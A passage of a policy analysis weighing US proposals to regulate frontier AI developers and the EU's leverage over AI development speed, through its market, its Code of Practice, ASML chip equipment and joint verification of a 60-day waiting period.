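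Sacks's objection about small firms depends on whom the plan would cover, which is not entirely clear from the outline. If Congress applied the plan only to frontier developers, a business that adapts a small model for its own use would have no obligations under it. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if the rules covered those models too.

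Amodei's September request for an antitrust exemption is harder to defend. The exemption would let competing laboratories coordinate how fast they improve their products. Competition law normally forbids this because rivals who agree to hold back can also keep prices high. Congress could reduce this danger by having a public agency set the pace, as the November plan would have one set the waiting period.

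### Europe's influence without frontier laboratories

Von der Leyen told the Parliament that Europe does not have to develop frontier technology to draw the greatest value from it. Affecting how fast it develops is harder. The EU's main source of influence is its market, which few developers would readily give up. But recursive self-improvement happens inside the laboratory, so an order that kept a model off the European market would not stop its developer from using it in San Francisco to build the next one. The order could also deprive European defenders of a tool they need.

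The Code of Practice offers a more direct route. It covers development as well as release, so officials could press signatories to add a waiting period to their safety frameworks. Anthropic would find this hard to refuse because it has proposed a waiting period itself. A company that objected could still invoke the disputed research exemption.

Europe also has power over the supply of chip-making equipment, because the Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells the machines used to print the most advanced chips. Restricting their sale would eventually slow every AI developer, careful or careless, but most of the chips for next year's models already exist or are in production. The Dutch government, which licenses the exports, would have to agree to the restriction, and the United States would almost certainly retaliate.

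The machines are more useful as a reason to include Europe in negotiations. The Netherlands and its partners could ask to help design any system that tracks where advanced chips go, in return for cooperating with American export controls. Such a system could help verify a slowdown.

Verification is also where cooperation with Britain and Canada could matter most. The UK's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office could jointly develop a way for inspectors to confirm that a laboratory had not used a new model in its research for 60 days, and test it at a willing company. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface warns that expertise at the frontier builds on itself, so Europe will need enough technical expertise of its own to judge what it is shown.
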